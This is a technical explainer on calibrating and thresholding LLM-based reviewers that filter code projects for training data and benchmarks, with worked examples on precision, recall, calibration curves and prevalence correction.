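A reliable reviewer should give the same verdict on correctness to two programs that do the same thing. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested this on 2,000 human-written solutions to beginners' contest problems in five programming languages. Half of the solutions were correct. The researchers changed comments or variable names, or added unused code, without affecting what the programs did. Six models released between 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged whether each version was correct.

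All six were affected. The largest drop for GPT-4o came from comments that described the task wrongly, which cut the share of correct Java programs it accepted from 86.5% to 59.8%. Comments in real projects often go out of date, so this could happen unintentionally. Across all models and languages, inaccurate comments changed accuracy by 15.3 percentage points on average, renamed variables by 4.3, and a single unused function by 3.1. Larger models were not always less affected. Inaccurate comments changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 points and that of the smaller GPT-4o mini by 16.1.

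Moon and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before giving its verdict on the Python programs. This made its verdicts steadier but less accurate. The average shift on incorrect programs fell from 8.4 points to 4.1, and accuracy on the unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

GPT-4o's strictness also depends on the code it reviews. It accepted 37% of the unaltered incorrect Python programs here, but less than 4% of the buggy HumanEval and MBPP solutions in Jin and Chen's shortest-prompt test. The prompts differed, and mistakes in contestants' honest attempts may be harder to spot than bugs planted in textbook solutions. A team therefore can't assume that a model's error rate on one collection of code holds for another.

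The wording of the prompt can have as large an effect as comments. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) left the code unchanged and added a short note to the prompt. They used 5,352 pairs of answers to coding tasks, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. In one version, the note called the first answer a refined revision and the second an unrefined draft, regardless of which was correct.

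On hard repair tasks, this note raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, from 43% to 62% when the correct answer came first, but lowered it from 55% to 37% when the correct answer came second. On easy repair tasks, the same note changed accuracy by only two or three percentage points. The note apparently influenced the model most when the code didn't make clear which answer was right. This is a concern for projects near a filter's threshold, which are probably the hardest to judge and where a one-point change in score alters the outcome.

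Larger models have this problem too. A commercial GPT model judged pairs of unit tests correctly 77.5% of the time without a note, but only 62.5% of the time when the note mentioned irrelevant features such as rich formatting. A project's star count or owner's name might be a similar cue in a filter's prompt, so it is safer to leave such facts out unless the rubric calls for them.

Some replies contain no usable verdict. Zhao and colleagues found that a general-purpose Qwen model answered in the required format on only about 44% of inputs, while a Qwen model specialised in code did so on about 99%. A script that treats a missing score as zero would reject projects because of the model's formatting. The script should instead repeat the call or pass the project to a person.

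### How far human reviewers agree with each other

No score can match two experienced programmers who disagree about a project. To measure such disagreement, Mittal and colleagues had human annotators judge 30 of the pairs in each setting. The annotators' majority matched the original developer's choice in 83% of the completions, 70% of the chat answers and 67% of the edits. With only 30 pairs per setting, the margins of error are 13 to 17 points either way. People probably did better on completions than the best judge, which reached 68%. In chat, the best judge's 67% is too close to the annotators' 70% to tell which did better. Some of the judges' errors therefore come from choices that are hard for anyone to predict.

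Human reviewers disagree with each other, which limits how often even a perfect model could agree with them. Suppose each reviewer makes the right keep-or-reject decision on 85% of projects, and their mistakes are independent. Two such reviewers would agree about 75% of the time. A model that was always right would agree with any one of them 85% of the time, and with the majority of three 94% of the time. So a model can agree with reviewers more often than they agree with each other, and a modest result against a single reviewer may partly reflect that reviewer's mistakes. ProjDevBench's 85.2% measures agreement with a majority vote, which removes some individual errors, so the model's agreement with any single annotator would probably be lower.

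Human review of whole repositories is rare at scale, but Savenkov (2026) describes a recent case in *CIDR*. Fermatix AI collected private repositories from companies for a research dataset that now holds 4,687 repositories. After an automatic size check, at least one person examined each repository's structure, commit messages and representative files. Reviewers were to reject anything below the standard of a mid-level professional developer, based on factors such as naming, error handling and separation of concerns. Two reviewers independently assessed some repositories to check consistency. The description of the review process doesn't include how often the two agreed, which is the baseline needed to judge a model's agreement with human reviewers.

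In the first collection campaign, the company accepted 2,545 of 4,449 submissions, or 57.2%. This is not the base rate of good code, because many submissions were rejected for reasons other than quality. Of the 1,837 rejections at the review stage, about 770 were for too little original code. The next most common reason, with about 40 cases, was that AI had written the code without meaningful human involvement. The reasons Savenkov lists account for fewer than half of the rejections and do not include poor quality.

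CIDR also shows how much a human verdict depends on the purpose of the dataset. In a catalogue of 4,225 of its repositories, 73.7% have no automated tests and about half have no README. The human reviewers accepted them because the dataset is meant to represent the code that companies use. A reviewer model whose rubric rewards tests and documentation would mark many of them down, but this disagreement would be little evidence of how well either the model or the humans review code. A team measuring agreement should give its human reviewers and its model the same rubric, as Lu and colleagues did.

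### From short snippets to whole projects

Some of these weaknesses probably carry over to whole projects. A repository contains far more comments and names than a contest solution, so more surface text can affect the score. Asking the model for faults is also likely to make it report more of them, whatever the length of the code.

The size of the effects is harder to predict, partly because it depends on how a team combines file scores. Suppose a model wrongly gives a failing score to 5% of good files, and these errors are independent. A project of 20 good files then has a 64% chance of containing at least one such error, and a filter that uses the lowest file score would reject it. One or two errors would have little effect on a filter that uses the average.

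Mittal and colleagues found that several judges with short input limits did worse when the input had to be cut to fit. On completions, Skywork Critic, which has a limit of 4,096 tokens, was 49% accurate on inputs that fit and 32% accurate on those that didn't. Newer models accept much longer inputs, but a large repository can still exceed their limits, and a filter that reads only some of the files loses context in a similar way.

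None of these studies tested a complete project filter by having people and a model score the same sample of existing repositories with the same rubric, then comparing which ones each would keep. ProjDevBench comes closest, but agents wrote its projects, mostly in C++, to meet detailed course assignments, and open-source projects usually have no such specification. Nor did the studies measure how well an agent that opens files and runs tests agrees with human reviewers on quality.

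The newest reviewer models named in the studies are GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Models have become much better at coding since then, so current ones may reject correct code far less often. It is less certain that they also match developers' preferences more closely. In Mittal and colleagues' data, GPT-5 was nine points more accurate than the older GPT-4o on completions but about one point less accurate on both chat and edits.

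A team can check its reviewer model with a modest number of human labels. If people label 100 randomly chosen candidates and the model agrees with them on 85, the margin of error is about 7 points either way. Recall needs a larger sample because only the good projects count towards it. With 30 good projects among the 100, a measured recall of 75% would have a margin of error of about 15 points.

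## What a given score means: calibration

An agreement rate describes a whole sample, so to know how far to trust a score of 7, a team has to find out how often projects that score 7 are good.

### Ranking and calibration

Take an invented pool of 1,000 candidate projects, 300 of which are good by the human label. Suppose the reviewer model scores them like this:

| Score | Good projects | Bad projects | Chance of being good |
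|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | 60 | 7 | 90% |
| 8 | 90 | 28 | 76% |
| 7 | 90 | 105 | 46% |
| 6 or less | 60 | 560 | 10% |

The model ranks these projects fairly well. In a random pair of one good and one bad project, the good one is in a higher row 72% of the time, in the same row 22% and in a lower row 6%. But the raw scores are easy to misread. More than half of the projects that score 7 out of 10 are bad, even though a 7 sounds like a pass. The share of good projects rises by 30 percentage points from a score of 7 to 8, but by only 13 from 8 to the top row.

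The last column depends on calibration. A model can rank projects well without being calibrated, like the earlier model that scored every project two points higher than the human reviewers did. Because 30% of the pool is good, a model that gave every project a 30% chance of being good would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between projects.

Models that judge code tend to be better at ranking programs than at giving them accurate scores. *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to damage working programs in controlled ways. An experienced programmer then checked the scores of all 1,962 programs on a scale from 0 (easier to rewrite than to repair) to 5 (ready for use). DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the programs using three methods. On the repairable programs, the models'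 rankings correlated moderately with the programmer's (0.33 to 0.49), but their average scores were 20% to 53% too low.

The most elaborate method let the model use tools and then had several judges discuss the code. With DeepSeek, it gave the best ranking, raising the correlation from 0.40 for a single prompt to 0.49. But it lowered agreement on the scores themselves from 0.32 to 0.20, on a measure where 1 is perfect. A team that switches to a more thorough reviewer may therefore rank projects better but still need a new threshold.

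Calibration can't fix a bad ranking, because it normally converts higher scores into higher or equal probabilities. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared ways of converting model scores to match human ratings of general answers, summaries and conversations. The best method overall cut the typical error from about 0.77 points to 0.53 on a five-point scale, but the typical rank correlation with the human ratings stayed at 0.494.

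### Building the table from human labels

A team can build its own version of the table by having people label part of the pool. Drawing a set number of projects from every score band is more efficient than taking a simple random sample. In the invented pool, 100 random projects would include only about 7 from the top row and 12 with a score of 8. The labellers shouldn't see the scores, which could sway their judgement.

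With 50 labels in a band, the margin of error is about 14 points either way if half of the projects are good, and about 8 points if around 10% or 90% are. With 100 labels, these margins shrink to about 10 and 6 points. So 50 labels per band is a reasonable minimum, or 200 in total for four bands, but bands where the threshold might fall should have 100 or more.

The lowest band needs care because it is so large. If 5 of 50 labelled projects there are good, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%, or between 27 and 132 good projects out of 620.

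Drawing equally from every band also distorts the overall share of good projects. In the example, if the team labeled 50 projects from each band, it would find about 111 good ones among 200, or 55%, although only 30% of the pool is good. To estimate the base rate, the team has to weight each band's share of good projects by the number of projects in the pool that fall in that band.

If the team treats every score as a separate band, some higher scores will, by chance, have a lower share of good projects than lower scores. Suppose 4 of 25 labelled projects with a score of 5 are good (16%), but only 2 of 25 with a score of 6 are (8%). *Isotonic regression* assumes only that the share of good projects never falls as the score rises, and it merges neighbouring scores until the estimates fit that assumption. Here it would assign 12% to both scores.

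*Logistic regression*, also known as Platt scaling in this use, fits a smooth S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

chance of being good = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × score))

With a = −8.5 and b = 1.2, the curve gives 48% at a score of 7, 75% at 8 and 91% at 9, close to the values in the invented table. It also separates scores within the bottom band, with 21% at 6 and 8% at 5. Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, but with few labels it also fits chance variation. If all five labelled projects with a score of 10 happen to be good, it will assign that score a probability of 100%.

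In studies of a closely related task, converting scores to a human scale, simple corrections mostly work better when labels are scarce. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), with 100 labels, a linear correction matched the human score distribution better than a flexible neural method did, and the two had equal errors on individual items. With 1,500 labels, the flexible method did better on every measure.

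Sunkavalli tested corrections on essays marked out of 1,000. Uncorrected model scores had a typical error of 191 points. Subtracting each model's average error, estimated from 10 human-scored essays, reduced this to 167. With 100 essays, the same correction reduced it to 160, and a straight-line fit reduced it to 154. Matching the entire distribution of model scores to that of the human scores did worse, with an error of 178.

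Subasic and colleagues found that a version of this last method worked best overall. Their result may differ because they had only five levels to match, which left more labels for each level. They also found that using ten times as many labels reduced the error by only 4.3%, and that 200 labels worked about as well as the full set.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) studied panels of models that choose the better of two answers. It recommends calibrating with a three-parameter variant of the logistic curve that can bend differently at each end, with a penalty that discourages large corrections. After calibration, panels of all available models usually gave better probabilities than panels of only the five most accurate. In theory, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because calibration can reverse its votes. A team with several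 reviewer models should therefore check what the weaker ones add before dropping them.

Whatever the curve, the team should set aside some labels to test it. A curve always looks better on the labels that shaped it.

### Why raw scores mislead

Many models use only part of the scale. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 15 answers from a Thai bar exam and gave each one either 3.5 or 7.5, although its written explanations were coherent. If a reviewer model did this, every threshold from 4 to 7 would keep the same projects. Other models' scores cluster near the top. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), answers that people had preferred nearly always received high scores, often above 8 out of 10, and the rejected answers scored only slightly lower. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge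 via Item Response Theory* (2026) notes that one model may use all five points of a scale while another effectively uses three.

Models also differ in severity. Sunkavalli's 12 models were almost equally good at ranking essays, with correlations with human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, but the average scores of the most lenient and the most severe were 219 points apart on the 1,000-point scale. With a fixed pass mark, this difference leads to many wrong decisions. Judged by the human scores, one severe model wrongly failed 56% of all the essays at a pass mark of 600. After a correction based on 100 human-scored essays, wrong fails fell to 10% of the set but wrong passes rose from 1% to 16%, so the model still misclassified about a quarter of the essays.

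How harshly a model grades can also vary between tasks. When Wang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on damaged programs, its average scores were 38% to 53% too low. In *DevBench*, the same model graded 450 short code completions, and its score differed from the human average by more than 2 points on 50 of them. It was too high on 31 of those 50, including 19 where the code looked plausible but contained a subtle bug, such as a loop boundary off by one. Calibration could lower the probability attached to such a score, but it couldn't separate the buggy completions from correct ones with the same score.

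Scores can also exaggerate differences. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared source code reconstructed from compiled programs with versions tidied up by a language model. The model used as a judge and a human rater ranked the code similarly, with a correlation of 0.77, but the judge's scores showed an improvement 2.8 times as large as the human's. The comparison used only one human rater and 20 pairs, so it isn't clear which of the two was wrong.

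A new version of the reviewer model can change what its scores mean. On a 1,000-point scale, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored Sunkavalli's essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, whereas Sonnet 4.5 had scored them 45 points higher than Sonnet 4. The 133-point drop would be 1.3 points on a 10-point scale, enough to move many projects across a threshold. Changing the prompt can also change what scores mean. When Sunkavalli reworded the English rubric, the order of the models from lenient to severe changed considerably, though a rewording in Portuguese had little effect.

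Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter (2026, *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review*) found that scores depended on the model when they scored about 1,200 applications to a research programme at Purdue University. GPT-4o was more lenient or erratic than GPT-5.2 on weak applications. The three models they tried typically differed by about 2 points out of 18 on strong applications, but by 4 or more on weak ones. The team had to revisit its human-scored examples whenever the model version changed.

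Recalibrating after a version change takes fairly little work because the human labels remain valid. A team can pin the model version where the provider allows it, keep the labelled projects, and have any new version score them again before refitting the curve. In Sunkavalli's tests, re-scoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes. The smallest change, of 19 points, took about 100 essays to detect.

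### Different kinds of project

A calibration curve for the whole pool can still be wrong for one part of it. ByteDance's team had this problem when it used model scores from 0 to 10 to select code-related web pages for *Seed-Coder*. Shopping sites, pages about colours and documentation sites scored high because of their tidy, standard layouts. Forums scored low despite useful content, mainly because of their irregular layout. The team gave each category its own threshold and sampling rate so that categories with tidy layouts wouldn't dominate the data.

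Suppose 70% of documentation pages that score 8 are useful, and so are 70% of forum pages that score 6. A single threshold of 8 would reject forum pages that are as likely to be useful as documentation it keeps, while a threshold of 6 would let in weaker documentation. With a separate calibration curve for each category, the team can require the same minimum probability of being useful for both.

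A reviewer model may give a polished web library a higher score than a research program that does its job equally well. But a low average score for a category of projects doesn't prove bias, because those projects may be worse. The team needs human labels from each category to distinguish bias from lower quality.

Full tables for five categories, with four score bands and 50 labels per band, would take 1,000 labels. A logistic curve with the same slope for every category but a different starting level for each needs fewer. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) similarly includes answer length in its calibration, because language models often give higher scores to longer answers whatever their quality. This improved the ranking. Calibration normally leaves the order of projects unchanged, but adding category or length can change it, since two projects with the same score can then receive different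 probabilities.

One of the five datasets in the comparison by Subasic and colleagues had a different rubric for each item, and no method calibrated its scores well. Scores are easier to calibrate when a filter applies one rubric to one kind of project.

### Regression to the mean

Even a model that is neither lenient nor severe on average will tend to overrate the projects it scores highest. Suppose the mean score in the pool is 5 and the reliability of the scores is 0.6. *Reliability* here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality, so the other 40% is error. Under a linear model, the expected quality of a project that scored 8 is:

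5 + 0.6 × (8 − 5) = 6.8

A high-scoring project's expected quality is lower than its score because most projects are near the middle of the range. A project that scored 8 may really be a 7 that the model overrated or a 9 that it underrated, and the pool contains more 7s than 9s. This effect, called *regression to the mean*, grows with the score's distance from the average. The expected quality is 6.2 for a project that scored 7, and 8 for one that scored 10. If the kept projects have an average score of 7.8, their expected average quality is about 6.7.

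The reliability figure has to come from a comparison with human labels, because repeated runs measure only consistency. If a team measured 0.9 from repeated runs and put that into the formula, it would expect a quality of 7.7 for the project that scored 8, when the better estimate is 6.8.

Human scores contain errors too, which can make a model look worse than it is. When Sunkavalli grouped essays by their human score, the models seemed to overrate the weakest fifth by 62 points and underrate the strongest fifth by 216. Some of this was regression to the mean, because the strongest group included essays that the human raters had overrated. Sunkavalli then used four sets of English essays with two human raters, grouping the essays by the first rater's score and comparing the models' scores with the second rater's. The models still overrated weak essays and underrated strong ones on two sets,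 but the pattern was absent on one and reversed on the other. A team that suspects its reviewer model of underrating the best projects should run the same check with two independent labels per project.

Probabilities from a labelled table need no extra correction for regression to the mean. The 76% for a score of 8 already reflects the bad projects that the model overrated. But regression to the mean can still mislead a team that re-scores only the projects it kept. Their average score will usually fall, even if neither the model nor the projects have changed, because the first round favoured projects whose scores were too high by chance.

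### Estimating the share of good projects in a pool

The share of projects that a filter keeps is a poor estimate of the share that are good. With a threshold of 7, the filter in the invented example keeps 38% of the 1,000 projects, but only 30% of the 1,000 are good. A team that knows the filter's error rates can correct the estimate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

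The formula needs two rates. One is recall, which medical statisticians call sensitivity. The filter keeps 240 of the 300 good projects, so its recall is 80%. The other is *specificity*, the share of bad projects that the filter rejects, which is 560 of 700, or also 80%. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the kept projects are a mixture of good ones that the filter recognised and bad ones that it let through:

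share kept = recall × share good + (1 − specificity) × (1 − share good)

Solving for the share of good projects gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*:

share good = (share kept + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.38 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.18 / 0.60, or 30%. The result is an estimate for the whole pool and doesn't identify which projects are good.

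Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language models and add a margin of error that covers uncertainty in the error rates. If the team in the example had estimated those rates from 100 good and 100 bad projects, the margin would be about 11 points either way. Labelling 200 random projects and counting the good ones would give a margin of about 6 points. According to their analysis, if recall and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to beat using the same number of human labels directly. They tested seven models on human preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough.

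For a single pool, a team can also combine the two sources. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a method that starts with the share of good projects in the labelled sample, then adjusts it if the filter keeps a larger or smaller share of the sample than of the whole pool. In the example, this would reduce the margin to between 5 and 6 points.

The Rogan–Gladen correction lets a team reuse the error rates on later pools. If the same filter keeps 26% of a new pool, the correction gives (0.26 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.10, so only 10% of the new projects are good.

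The table of probabilities can't be reused for a pool with a different base rate. In the first pool, 30% of the good projects and 4% of the bad ones scored 8. If the same rates hold in a new pool of 1,000 with 100 good projects, 30 good and 36 bad projects will score 8. A project with that score then has a 45% chance of being good, down from 76% in the first pool. The team can recalculate each row like this without collecting new labels.

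Both calculations assume that the model treats good and bad projects in the new pool as it did in the old one. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption when it applies the correction. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of reviewer comments on scientific papers made similar points. On 164 pairs with known answers, its sensitivity was 87% and its specificity 97%, and the study applied these rates to 65,704 pairs. For a code filter, the assumption is doubtful if the new pool has a different programming language or kind of project. In that case, the team should label a new sample.

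The correction also becomes unstable when the filter is barely better than chance. With recall and specificity both at 60%, the denominator is only 0.2, so an error of 2 points in the share kept changes the answer by 10 points. When the model finds nothing, no formula can recover the true rate. This happened in *Catching One in Five* (2026), where a model checking conversations handled by AI agents caught only about a fifth of the known types of problem and flagged none in one batch. Similarly, if a strict filter keeps no projects from a small collection, the collection may still contain good ones.

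## How the threshold is chosen and what it costs

Calibration gives the chance that a project with a certain score is good. A team still has to decide how high that chance must be. In the invented pool of 1,000 projects, 300 of which are good, three possible thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | Projects kept | Good projects kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and up | 380 | 240 | 63% | 80% |
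| 8 and up | 185 | 150 | 81% | 50% |
| 9 and up | 67 | 60 | 90% | 20% |

Raising the threshold improves precision and lowers recall, but the ratio of bad to good projects removed varies. Going from 7 to 8 removes 105 bad projects and 90 good ones, while going from 8 to 9 removes another 90 good projects but only 28 bad ones. Teams choose a threshold by convention, by the share of the pool they want to keep, by the precision they require, or by weighing how harmful each kind of mistake is.

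### A round number

Many teams pick a threshold that sounds reasonable, such as 7 out of 10. Others reuse an existing one, as Stack-Edu did with FineWeb's threshold of 3 out of 5. Either approach takes no work and is easy to describe, but it is hard to tell from the number alone how strict the filter is.

*DKL* (2026) used Llama 3.1 70B to rate question–answer pairs from 1 to 10 and kept only those that scored 10. This threshold, the strictest possible, still kept 1,867 of 2,694 pairs (69%). It removed about 71% of the pairs that people had called ill-formed.

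Scores from hand-written rules need a cut-off too. *SWE-PRBench* gives each repository up to 100 points and excludes those below 60. The score is meant to find projects where people seriously discuss pull requests (proposed code changes). The share of substantive human comments in recent reviews earns up to 30 points, recent activity up to 25, tests 20, a steady volume of pull requests 15, and a low star count 10. A repository with no serious discussion could therefore score 70 and pass.

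A further filter catches such cases by requiring at least two substantive human comments on each pull request. A final cut on a separate score then reduced the remaining 700 pull requests to 350. Of the 100 repositories that passed the 60-point threshold, 35 had no pull request in the final benchmark. One advantage of the rules over a reviewer model is that anyone can recompute a repository's points and see where they came from.

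### A fixed share of the pool

A team can also rank the candidates and keep a fixed share or number. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the usual method for web text, in which a small classifier scores every document and the builders keep the top fraction. *Seed-Coder* instead dropped the lowest-scoring tenth of its files, to balance quality against diversity. CodeTaste kept its 160 highest-scoring commits in each run.

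This method fixes the size of the kept set in advance. Only the order of the scores matters, so it makes no difference whether the reviewer model is harsh or lenient. Ties can complicate the cutoff. To keep 100 projects from the invented pool, a team would take all 67 from the top row and then have to choose 33 of the 118 that scored 8, either at random or by a finer score.

The larger problem is that the share stays the same when the pool gets worse. Suppose a new pool of 1,000 projects has only 100 good ones, and the reviewer model scores good and bad projects as before. A threshold of 8 now keeps 95 projects, of which 50 are good, so its precision falls from 81% to 53%. A team that always keeps the top 185 must also take 90 projects that scored 7, fewer than a fifth of which are good, and its precision falls to 36%.

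Builders of training data can compare thresholds by training a model on the data each one keeps. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) did this for web text in several languages. It required every scorer to rank a document above either 60% or 70% of the pool. The stricter threshold consistently gave better models. The looser one also beat an older rule-based filter, and in Spanish it did so while keeping over 9% more text.

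So a strict threshold can help when the pool is huge, but it may matter less than it seems. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found training on web text "surprisingly resilient" to poor data. It also found that a common filter for English left 28.2% of the data, and one against repetitive text left 45.3%. A quality threshold added after such filters is often applied to a pool that has already lost most of its documents.

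### A required precision

With labelled projects, a team can decide what precision it needs and choose the lowest threshold that reaches it, because that threshold keeps the most good projects. In the invented table, a team that needs 80% precision would accept scores of 8 and up, which gives 81%.

The 81% precision is safely above 80% only if the figure is exact. A team normally estimates precision from a sample, and a threshold that reaches 80% in the sample may fall short in the whole pool. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) addresses the same problem in models that judge whether answers are correct. It uses labelled examples to choose a cut-off that keeps the error rate below a set limit with a stated confidence, such as 95%.

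For a code filter, this means that measured precision must exceed the target by a safety margin. If a team labels 50 kept projects from a large pool, at least 45 must be good before it can be 95% sure that precision is 80% or more. It should expect about 41 good projects at a threshold of 8 and about 45 at a threshold of 9, so even the higher threshold would pass only a little more than half the time. With 200 labels, 170 good projects are enough, and a threshold of 9 would almost always pass.

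Small audits therefore show little about a filter's accuracy. *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026) used GPT-5 to filter an evaluation set, then had people check 15 accepted and 15 rejected items. They agreed with the model on 70% of them. The paper describes the kept items as high-precision, with some loss of recall. But even if all 15 accepted items had been good, the true precision could have been as low as 82%.

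*DSEffi-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data science code, used larger samples. Two of its authors labelled 385 items for each filtering stage. That number comes from the standard formula for a margin of 5 points either way in the worst case, when half of the items are good:

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385

A team that tries many thresholds should also check the winner on fresh labels. The threshold that looks best has usually had some luck.

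*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* also lets the model give no verdict when it is too uncertain, and a code filter can do the same with two thresholds. In the invented pool, the team could keep projects that scored 8 or higher, reject those that scored 6 or lower, and have people read the 195 that scored 7. If the readers found the 90 good ones, the team would keep 275 projects, 240 of them good. No single threshold can match that combination of 87% precision and 80% recall. At an hour per project, the reading would take 195 hours instead of 1,000.

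### Two thresholds in one filter

*UltraData-Code* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) based its thresholds on both a required precision and a round number. Its training dataset covers 11 programming languages. One small model estimates relevance, the likelihood from 0 to 1 that a file contains algorithmic logic. Another predicts the 0–10 quality score that a larger model would give with the *Seed-Coder* prompt. A third identifies files to exclude, such as generated or empty ones. A file must pass all three checks.

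To set the relevance threshold, they set aside a tenth of their labelled files and tried every value from 0.50 to 0.85 in steps of 0.01. A value qualified if at least 85% of the files it kept were relevant. It also had to keep at least 80% of the files whose main purpose is to implement an algorithm. Among the qualifying values, they took the one with the highest F0.5, a measure that combines precision and recall but gives precision more weight:

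F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

The best threshold depends on the measure. In the invented pool, F0.5 is higher at a threshold of 8 (0.72) than at 7 (0.66), but the more common F1, which weights precision and recall equally, is higher at 7 (0.71) than at 8 (0.62). Whoever picks the measure is therefore deciding how much worse a bad inclusion is than a missed good project, often without saying so.

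For Python, the search selected a threshold of 0.85, the highest value that Tu and colleagues tried, so an even higher one might have done better. The labels are a bigger limitation. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each file by its main purpose, and rules written with GPT-5.5's help marked more files as relevant. The required 85% precision therefore measures agreement with these labels and doesn't show how often a human reviewer would agree.

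They set the quality threshold at 3 out of 10 for every language, without a search. It removes only the lowest scores, and 92% of the Python files pass. To find out what each check contributed, they trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 10 billion further tokens of Python from differently filtered data. The table shows its average result on HumanEval, MBPP and harder versions of both:

| How the training files were selected | Average result |
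|---|---|
| No selection | 25.2 |
| Quality only | 24.0 |
| Relevance only | 37.1 |
| Relevance and quality | 36.8 |
| Relevance and exclusion | 38.3 |
| All three | 43.1 |

The full filter gained almost 18 points, but that is the effect of the whole selection step. The quality threshold on its own did slightly worse than no selection, and adding it to relevance made almost no difference. It helped only after the excluded files were removed, when it added nearly 5 points. Tu and colleagues conclude that the checks work best together. They may be right, but they give only one result for each setting, and one would not normally expect a threshold that removes so few files to matter so much.

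The tests are also short algorithmic problems, which suit a filter that selects for algorithms. Wei, Han and Samdani raised a similar objection to filters for educational value.

### A balance of costs

A required precision leaves open why it should be 80% and not 70%. The answer depends on how much harm a bad project does compared with the loss of a good one. Let p be the chance that a project is good, c_bad the cost of keeping a bad project and c_missed the cost of rejecting a good one. The expected costs of the two decisions are:

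cost of keeping = (1 − p) × c_bad

cost of rejecting = p × c_missed

Keeping the project is the better decision if it costs no more than rejecting it. Rearranged, this gives a minimum for p:

keep if p ≥ c_bad / (c_bad + c_missed)

If including a bad project is as harmful as missing a good one, the bar is 0.5. If it is four times as harmful, the bar is 4/5, or 0.8. Projects that score 8 then fail, because only 76% of them are good.

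A threshold of 9 costs 268 units in total, while a threshold of 8 costs 290. The difference comes from the projects that scored 8. Accepting them adds 90 good projects, which saves 90 units, and 28 bad ones, which cost 4 units each, or 112. If the team had required a precision of 80%, it would have chosen a threshold of 8, because the projects scoring 8 and up have a precision of 81%. But that average includes the projects scoring 9 and 10, which are good 90% of the time and would pass under either threshold.

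Few teams know exactly how much harm a mistake does, but a rough estimate is often enough to choose a threshold. In the invented pool, 8 is the best threshold if accepting a bad project does between 0.9 and 3.2 times as much harm as missing a good one. Between 3.2 and about 8.6 times, 9 is best. Above that, accepting even the projects in the top row does more harm than good, and the team needs a better filter or human review.

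In a large training set, accepting a bad task or missing a good one does little harm. In a benchmark, a bad task affects every model's score, while missing a good one only means finding another candidate. This favors a higher threshold, as long as there are other candidates. *SWE-rebench V2* relaxes its repository filter for languages with few candidates. For common languages such as Python and Java, it accepts only repositories with at least 25 stars and 15 closed issues, which keeps about 20% of the repositories but about 80% of the tasks. For rarer languages, it lowers these limits to 10 stars and one closed issue.

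A strict threshold can also be justified when a model grades answers. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with human labels on 292 attempts to combine conflicting changes to a program. At the default threshold of 0.5, the model accepted none of the bad attempts but only 64.6% of the good ones. The paper treats a false acceptance as the fatal error because it would inflate every later result. But since there were no false acceptances at 0.5, a lower threshold might have recovered many of the good attempts while accepting few bad ones.

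The best threshold also depends on the share of good projects in the pool. In the pool with only 100 good projects, a project that scores 8 has a 45% chance of being good, and one that scores 9 or 10 has a 69% chance. If accepting a bad project is as harmful as rejecting a good one, a project needs at least a 50% chance of being good, so the best threshold rises from 8 to 9. If the required chance is 80%, no project qualifies. A team can estimate the share of good projects in a new pool with the Rogan–Gladen correction.

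The rule doesn't account for variety. It assigns the same value to every good project, although the only good compiler in a pool probably adds more to a benchmark than another good web library.

### Reading precision and recall the right way round

Published figures can mislead if they describe the items that a filter removes and a reader takes them to describe the items it keeps. *SWE-rebench V2* is a good example. Before it adopted a filter for unclear task descriptions, the team tested several prompts on 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three people had rated how well specified each task was, from 0 for clear to 3 for almost impossible to understand. The prompts included these:

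| Prompt | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions adapted from those given to the human raters | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| The same, with extra advice written by GPT-5.2 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| The adapted instructions, plus the reference solution and tests | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.65 |

The team chose the last prompt because it considered precision particularly important. The paper doesn't say which class its figures for this prompt describe. The numbers suggest that it isn't the good tasks, so the filter probably isn't so strict that it keeps only a tenth of them.

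The size of that class follows from the table. Errors are either missed members of the class or false alarms, and together they make up 1 minus the accuracy. If s is the share of tasks in the class, then for the chosen prompt:

s × (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.17 / 0.83) = 0.35

This gives s = 0.38, and the other prompts give almost the same value. If the class were the clear tasks, the chosen prompt would keep only about 5% of all tasks. The pipeline's filter actually kept 33,049 of 41,349 tasks, or 80%. The class must therefore be the underspecified tasks, and with a recall of 0.10, 90% of them get through.

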